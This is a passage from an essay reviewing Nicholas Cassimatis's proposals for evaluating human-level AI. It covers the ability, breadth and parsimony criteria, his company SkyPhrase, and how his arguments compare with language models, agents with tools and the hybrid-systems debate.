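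Cassimatis relied on Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people have limited time, information and mental capacity and so rarely reason in the best possible way. He concluded that researchers in human-level AI should not judge their results by whether they are optimal or formally correct. Besold agreed that people rarely reason optimally, but thought the problem was the choice of standard. He suggested that researchers could develop standards of rationality that better match what people do, or compare machines with the scores people actually get.

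Besold treated Cassimatis's complaint about processing power and speed as part of the same issue. He granted that people probably have no special way around problems that are too complex for computers, but said that this does not rule out quantitative assessment. That is true, but it does not answer the 2006 paper's objection, because a researcher can measure a planner's speed precisely without knowing whether a faster planner brings human-level AI any closer.

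Cassimatis objected to relying on psychology and neuroscience because their experiments usually isolate one capacity, which may not be important to the larger problem, and average over many people, which hides how any one person thinks in a particular situation. Besold accepted both observations but defended the averages. He argued that an average can always be read as one possible person, and that researchers can turn it into a prediction about an individual by adding that individual's circumstances.

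The first half of that defence is weak. Suppose half of a group solves a puzzle in ten seconds by spotting a trick, and the other half works through it in fifty. The average is thirty seconds, but there may be no method that takes a person thirty seconds. The second half of the defence is more convincing, if the experimenters recorded the relevant circumstances. Besold said little about the more serious of the two objections, that the isolated capacities may not be the important ones.

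His main remedy was psychometric AI, which Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski had presented at the Arlington symposium. It counts a system as intelligent only if it excels at every established and validated test of intelligence. Researchers get numerical scores, and a system does not have to be perfect because human results set the standard. Besold remarked that Cassimatis had close ties to this kind of work.

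But psychologists validate these tests on people, whose abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who does well on number puzzles can almost certainly hold a conversation too, while a program with the same score may be able to do nothing else. José Hernández-Orallo argues in an OECD chapter on evaluating AI that human tests cannot be used directly to measure machines. Requiring a system to do well on every test reduces the problem, but its builders could still prepare it for each test separately.

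Comparing machines with people also takes more care than Besold's short paper suggests. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) ran a study with human participants on ten existing AI benchmarks. They criticise benchmarks for using "correct" answers that nobody has checked against people's responses, allowing too little for disagreement and uncertainty among people, and relying on simplified tasks that don't resemble real situations.

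### Choosing better problems

Besold left aside Cassimatis's own proposals, which answer part of the criticism. Cassimatis wanted to measure progress. He thought the field badly needed a success, but that many people dismissed anything short of full human-level AI as hype. A researcher who made an important advance with no immediate use had no good way to prove its importance.

His 2006 paper lists four properties of a good challenge problem. It should be difficult enough to require a real advance, but easy in the sense that researchers can reach the difficult part without much irrelevant work. It should also be incremental, so that they can demonstrate partial progress, and general, meaning it involves issues that come up in many other domains.

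Cassimatis's own example was a system that has to work out what happened in physical events partly hidden from view, such as an object passing behind a screen. He took some scenes from research on child development and made up others. Once his model could handle one class of scenes, he looked for another that required a different form of reasoning, such as estimating probabilities or giving up a conclusion when new evidence arrived, and extended the model to cover it.

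These scenes are difficult because the system must connect what it sees with what it infers, and track what stays the same when something else changes. But they are easy in that they require few facts, unlike Middle East politics, which Cassimatis used as a contrast. Each new class of scenes the system can handle counts as progress. The parser gave him a reason to think the same machinery would be useful elsewhere.

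The weakness of this method is that Cassimatis set the problems, built the model and revised it until it passed. The essay *What cognitive science can learn from AI* calls this danger "setting your own homework". The method would have been more convincing if somebody else had supplied new scenes after he finished the model.

Later researchers have built shared tests of this kind. Moore, Oakes and Romero (2022) describe IntPhys 2019, which uses a game engine to generate scenes inspired by infant psychology and checks whether an AI system can tell which are physically plausible. They also describe the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, based on research with infants, and their own project, PIAGET, which combines and extends such tests. These benchmarks come close to what Cassimatis wanted. He distrusted scores only when a system could master the tasks without becoming more intelligent.

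Cassimatis made the same distinction about chess. People often cite chess programs as proof that AI can succeed by brute force, examining huge numbers of moves, without shedding any light on human thought. He blamed the goal researchers chose once their programs had become chess masters, which was to make them grandmasters. If researchers had instead tried to build programs that could learn new games and carry over skills from old ones, he argued, brute force would not have been enough, and they would probably have learned something about human intelligence from many of the new ideas they needed.

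This is a guess about research that nobody had done, and part of it is doubtful. A program that accepts the rules of any board game and searches through possible moves could play an unfamiliar game without having learned anything from the previous one. Requiring the system to carry over skills is more demanding, but even that test must limit practice, because a system that can practice indefinitely has little need for its earlier experience.

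A later series of tests, ARC-AGI, sets such a limit. In his talk *Measuring AGI*, Kamradt (2025), president of the ARC Prize Foundation, argues that benchmarks should measure how efficiently systems acquire unfamiliar skills compared with people. He draws on the work of the AI researcher François Chollet, who devised the foundation's original puzzles. In the newer ARC-AGI-3, a system enters a game-like environment and has to explore it, infer the rules and adapt.

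### Ability, breadth and parsimony

In 2008 Cassimatis, Paul Bello and Pat Langley proposed three criteria for judging models of what they called higher-order cognition, which includes reasoning, solving problems and holding a conversation. *Ability* is how well a model does these things, and how well it learns, compared with people. *Breadth* is the range of situations in which it can do them. *Parsimony* is how few mechanisms it needs. They argued that a close fit to experimental data is valuable for other reasons but measures none of the three.

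The criteria make the most sense together. A chess program can have great ability in one area, so breadth matters. A designer could add breadth by bundling a thousand separate programs, so parsimony matters too. But a very simple model that can't do much doesn't explain human thought.

The three also recommended five activities, with support from the history of cognitive science and comparisons with other sciences:

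- building models within a cognitive architecture;
- doing AI research;
- measuring a model's ability and then extending it;
- finding parallels between the structures of different domains;
- using one model to explain several phenomena.

The list describes Cassimatis's own work closely, and the parser alone covers most of it.

Ability is the simplest criterion to score, at least for a particular task, because researchers can compare the system with people doing the same task. Breadth is harder because there is no agreed way to count situations. A system that learns fifty more board games can do fifty more things, but most people would say that learning to cook would broaden it more. In *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems* (2009), Laird, Wray and colleagues, including Langley, presented their discussion of how to evaluate such systems as only a "first step".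 Langley therefore still regarded evaluation as an open problem a year after he helped to propose the criteria.

Scores for parsimony depend on what the scorer counts, so either Polyscheme or a neural network could be rated as simpler. Polyscheme has one main loop and four common functions, but each specialist also has its own methods. A neural network may have a single learning rule and billions of adjustable numbers.

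A model is clearly better than another if it is at least as good on all three criteria and better on one. Most comparisons will be less clear, since one model might converse better while another handles more situations with fewer mechanisms, and the criteria don't settle which is the greater advance. Someone who only wants human-level AI should be willing to sacrifice parsimony, because Cassimatis defined that goal entirely by behaviour. Someone who wants to understand the mind has more reason to value parsimony, though perhaps not always. Dubova (2025), in a paper on when simpler models help science, contrasts Chomsky's small set of universal grammatical rules with large language models, which are far more complex but offer insights into language that traditional theories do not.

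Breadth has gained support within cognitive science. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) urges researchers to widen their experimental tasks to better match the range of settings their theories are meant to cover. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* gives a good reason to do this early. The best solution to each task alone may be quite different from the one that handles all of them fairly well, so a modeller who perfects a model of one task and plans to broaden it later may have to start again.

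## How do his arguments look after deep learning?

Cassimatis launched SkyPhrase in 2011 to sell language-understanding technology. ArnoldIT's *Yahoo Snaps Up NLP Startup SkyPhrase* (2013) reports that the company's algorithms grew out of research he and some of his graduate students had done at Rensselaer.

By late 2012 SkyPhrase's software could search Gmail, Twitter and the travel site Orbitz. A user could ask for "emails that Jane sent me during the holidays containing pictures", an example from MacSurfer's *Artificial-Intelligence Professor Makes a Search App to Outsmart Siri*. The article's reporter tried SkyPhrase's sample queries on Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which could not answer them. But the email app could search only by subject line, sender, time and type of attachment, not by the text of a message. The reporter thought it looked more like a demonstration than a finished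 service.

Cassimatis described his method as "We memorize the dictionary to read the Library of Congress", while Siri was trying to memorise the library. His kind of program stores words and ways of combining them, so it can work out a question that nobody wrote down in advance. In an October 2013 press release, SkyPhrase contrasted this with fitting each question to a preprogrammed pattern. One of its sample questions was "Which quarterbacks averaged the fewest interceptions in 2012?" A program built his way can find the quarterbacks, keep only their 2012 games, calculate each player's average and choose the lowest. If it has entries for ten kinds of player, ten statistics and ten seasons, those thirty entries and one rule for combining them cover a thousand questions.

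The Thiel Foundation's *Breakout Labs Funds Two Companies Creating Radically Distinct Interfaces* (2013), which announced a grant to SkyPhrase, describes the company's technology as combining logical and "biologically-inspired statistical approaches".

By the end of 2013 SkyPhrase covered web traffic and American football statistics. Cassimatis had used football to illustrate the profusion problem in 2006, but the questions in the press release avoid that problem because football data alone can answer them. According to TechRadar's *Yahoo reaches for SkyPhrase in a natural language processing purchase*, SkyPhrase said that developers who knew little about linguistics or AI could easily add other subjects. Such additions would have been a good commercial test of Cassimatis's hope that one core could serve many domains. In December Yahoo bought the company for an undisclosed sum and moved its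 four people to Yahoo Labs in New York. ArnoldIT relays a journalist's worry that Yahoo would use the technology to improve its own products and not share it with outside developers.

### What he has said since

Khan writes that Cassimatis, in their 2024 conversation, suspected language models might reach their limits very soon. Cassimatis compared the excitement about them with the earlier waves that followed the therapist chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, Deep Blue's chess in the 1990s and Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in the early 2010s. He observed that more than a year after its release, ChatGPT had not replaced web search or revolutionised software engineering.

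The forecast of an early limit was wrong. Language models have kept improving since then, and software engineers now hand them whole tasks.

By 2025 Cassimatis's company, Dry.ai, was building a product for language models. In *Show HN*, a Hacker News forum post, kooshaazim (2025) complains that a chatbot forgets a user's training run or favourite tutorial when the chat closes. The poster's team had built a database that a language model could search and update during one conversation and use again in the next. An account in Cassimatis's name answered a question about the price.

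Neither source revisits his 2006 arguments one by one, but his criteria are specific enough for others to apply to current systems.

### Was one learning method too confining?

Cassimatis argued that training a neural network only produces another neural network, with the same weaknesses. Large language models are neural networks that acquire much of their ability by predicting the next piece of a text. The training program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the network's connections to make the right answer more likely. Developers later add other training, including practice on problems whose answers a computer can check.

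This turned out to be much less confining than he expected, partly because a network that can write can use other formalisms. It can write a program, a logical formula or a formal proof, which ordinary software can then run or check.

For example, a network may make mistakes in long multiplication when it predicts the digits one after another, but it can write a short program that computes the product correctly.

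The profusion problem has held up better than his view of learning. In Stony Brook University's *Niranjan on AI and NLP*, the language researcher Niranjan Balasubramanian says, much as Cassimatis did, that real language understanding requires "everything", including world knowledge, common sense, syntax and context. But Balasubramanian credits larger models with making it possible, at huge expense and with a huge environmental impact. *Advances in NLP*, an earlier review, listed four reasons for progress in language technology: computing power, data, machine learning and a richer understanding of how language works. Large language models owe most of their gains to the first three, and their builders did not have to write the grammar rules.

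Guessing is one of the most troublesome remaining weaknesses. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates don't measure how many questions each model got right, and a model that declined every question would get the best possible score, 0%. Still, all four models are neural networks, so the method alone cannot explain the nearly fifteenfold difference between the highest and lowest rates.

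### The scheduling assistant

Cassimatis predicted that a program able to discuss someone's schedule as well as a human assistant would be "a tremendous advance", even if its reaction times did not match a person's. Language models can now hold that kind of conversation, and he was right about the reaction times, because the achievement would be no smaller if a chatbot took twice as long as a human assistant to reply.

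He also expected the builders to have solved the integration and relevance problems along the way. What they found was a mechanism that could learn to handle much of both. Suppose a user has mentioned a dentist's appointment on Tuesday and then writes, "Move lunch to the day after the dentist." The network represents each word as a list of numbers. To update its representation of one word, it calculates how much to take from each earlier word, using a procedure called attention:

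weight of word *j* for word *i* ∝ exp(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*)

Here *qᵢ* is a list of numbers representing the information useful for interpreting word *i*, *kⱼ* is a list representing the information available from word *j*, and *d* is the length of each list. The better the two match, the larger the weight. The network scales the weights so that they add up to one, then mixes in information from the other words in those proportions. It can therefore combine information from "Tuesday" with the second "dentist", and later layers can use the result to infer that lunch should move to Wednesday.

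In a neural language model, grammar, meaning and knowledge of what people usually want all affect the same numbers, so the model can use them together without waiting for separate modules to finish. This is close to the mixing Cassimatis wanted, though it happens inside a single formalism. He also wanted a way to avoid checking everything, and he might not have liked that the simplest language models use every connection in every prediction. This is practical because the hardware does an enormous number of calculations at once. Many newer models use only part of the network for each word, and they learn which part to use.

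His prediction fails on one important point, because he assumed that the builders would have to understand how their system did all this. Engineers designed attention and the training procedure, but training set the weights, and researchers are still trying to find out what many of them do. An assistant can therefore work without anyone knowing much about how it understands a request.

### New games and old skills

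Cassimatis wanted game-playing programs to learn new games and carry over skills from old ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which appeared in 2017, could learn new games. It used the same learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting from only the rules and playing itself millions of times. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so nothing AlphaZero learned about chess helped it play Go.

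AlphaZero supports part of what he said about brute force. It examined roughly a thousandth as many chess positions per second as the leading conventional program, because its network had learned which moves were worth considering. It also combined two methods, using the network to guide a search and the search results to train the network.

The unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 are closer to his proposal. A language model can apply anything it has learned from reading about games, and that would be a real transfer of skill. But if its developers had trained it on thousands of similar games, a high score would be weaker evidence that it could learn something unfamiliar.

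### Ability and breadth in 2026

Cassimatis, Bello and Langley proposed three criteria, and language models are far ahead of any cognitive model from 2006 on two of them, ability and breadth. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* observes that most cognitive models still deal with one simple experiment, while natural intelligence has to learn many tasks. It compares an adaptive system to a mirror that may only reflect the structure of the test in front of it, so a model that learns a memory experiment may reveal more about the experiment than about memory.

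His doubts about relying on scores still apply. An average score of 50% could mean that a model completes half the tasks of every kind, or all the tasks of one kind and none of another.

Cassimatis would probably have wanted to know whether the failures had a common cause, which averages do not show. If a model fails at many jobs because it loses track of what it has already tried, fixing that should improve all of them, but if it fails at each job for a different reason, the developers may have to fix the problems one at a time.

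### A substrate nobody designed

A language model pretrained on general text looks a lot like the substrate Cassimatis hoped for. A company builds it once, and people use it for contracts, recipes or code by describing what they want. He expected researchers to need a way of restating new problems in terms the substrate could handle, but with a language model an ordinary request is often enough.

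On this reading, his main mistake was expecting progress to come from identifying a small set of problems, such as reasoning about time, space and causes, and solving each as well as people do. The developers of language models made no such list, and their networks learned about time, space, aeroplanes and the stock market all at once.

Cassimatis's evidence for the substrate was that people can think about aeroplanes with mechanisms that evolved before aeroplanes existed. A language model's training data includes text about aeroplanes from the start, so its ability to discuss them doesn't show that it is reusing something it first learned about simpler objects.

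Researchers could look for this reuse inside the network. In Jackendoff's scheme, "John entered the room" and "John received $100" share the concept GO. If both sentences activated the same internal features, and disabling those features made the model worse at reasoning about both movement and money, that would suggest a common core. If the features were mostly separate, the model would be closer to a large collection of special skills.

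Another explanation for the generality of these models is the experience they learn from. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* argues that the richness and scale of a system's experience change how it learns, and *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* makes a related case about learning from naturalistic data. If they are right, varied experience may produce much of the generality that Cassimatis expected from a carefully chosen core. That would still not explain why people need so much less text than a language model does.

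### Models with memory and tools

Recent history can also be read as a return to the integration Cassimatis argued for, because many current systems combine a pretrained network with other components. An agent, for example, is a program that lets a language model take a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code, using the result of each to select the next. Some agents also have a store of memories or a proof checker.

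Suppose a user asks an agent Cassimatis's football question about the first Steelers game after "my daughter's birthday". The model searches its memory store for the date, finds 9 October, looks up the team's schedule and picks the first game after that date. If the store lists two daughters, the agent can ask which one the user means. SkyPhrase's developers would have had to connect a source of family birthdays to the football data, whereas the model selects the source it needs during the conversation.

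The relevance problem also arises for these memory stores. Anthropic's *MCP Memory* (2026), an entry in the company's directory of add-ons, describes a service that learns which facts are useful to an agent and "lets the rest fade". Similarly, in the older architecture ACT-R, a memory becomes easier to retrieve with each use and harder to retrieve as time passes.

Some researchers explicitly connect language agents to cognitive architectures. Sumers, Yao and colleagues, in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), describe agents as having a working memory for the current task, long-term memories for experiences, facts and skills, and a repeated cycle of choosing an action. Wray, Kirk and Laird, in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (2025), look for designs that recur in older architectures and find several of them in language agents. They use the missing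 ones to suggest what agent builders should work on next.

Kirk, Wray and colleagues, including Laird, had already tried combining a language model directly with a cognitive architecture in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (2024). Their agent asked the model for many possible ways to carry out a household task, checked each one against what it knew about its surroundings and its own abilities, and asked the model to repair any that would not work. It completed between 77% and 94% of its tasks without human supervision, and all of them when a person could indicate preferences. The language model supplied knowledge that would have taken the researchers a long time to write, and the architecture caught suggestions that made no sense in that room.

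How closely a language model with tools resembles Polyscheme depends on when the parts interact. Cassimatis objected to modules that exchange only finished results, as a web search does, or a proof checker that checks only completed proofs. But if the checker rejects a single step while the model is still looking for a proof, the result can change what the model tries next, as Cassimatis wanted. Even then, the parts have unequal roles, unlike his specialists. The language model chooses which tool to use and interprets the result, so it also does the difficult job that Polyscheme gave to the focus manager.

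### Gary Marcus and his critics

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made the best-known recent case for combining methods. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he called for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He also wanted these systems to have large stores of knowledge, ways of reasoning with it, and internal models of the world that they could update. This is close to what Cassimatis wanted, although Marcus wrote after deep learning had become dominant.

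Marcus also published an essay in 2022 called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Progress since then shows that deep learning had not reached a general limit with that year's systems. His case for hybrids does not depend on that forecast, and in July 2025 he argued that models which run code to solve problems had proved him right about hybrids.

Marcus often illustrated the limits of language models with questions they got wrong. Scott Alexander replied in *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* (2022) that larger models went on to answer many of these questions correctly, so such mistakes were weak evidence of what the method could never do.

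Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun made a deeper objection in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022). They accepted that intelligent systems need to manipulate symbols, but argued that a neural network might learn to do so, much as people learn arithmetic, without engineers building in the ability. On this view, a model that writes and runs a program is using a tool, like a person with a calculator, and this does not make the model itself a hybrid.

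Part of this disagreement is about whether the code interpreter counts as part of the system. If it does, the system is a hybrid of the kind Marcus describes; otherwise, Browning and LeCun can say that a neural network learned to use a computer. Experiments can settle the narrower question of how much the outside tools contribute. Researchers could test the same model on a set of unfamiliar problems with and without its code interpreter and proof checker, allowing it the same amount of computing each time. If it did much worse without the tools, that would support Marcus's claim that neural networks need symbolic help, at least for those problems.
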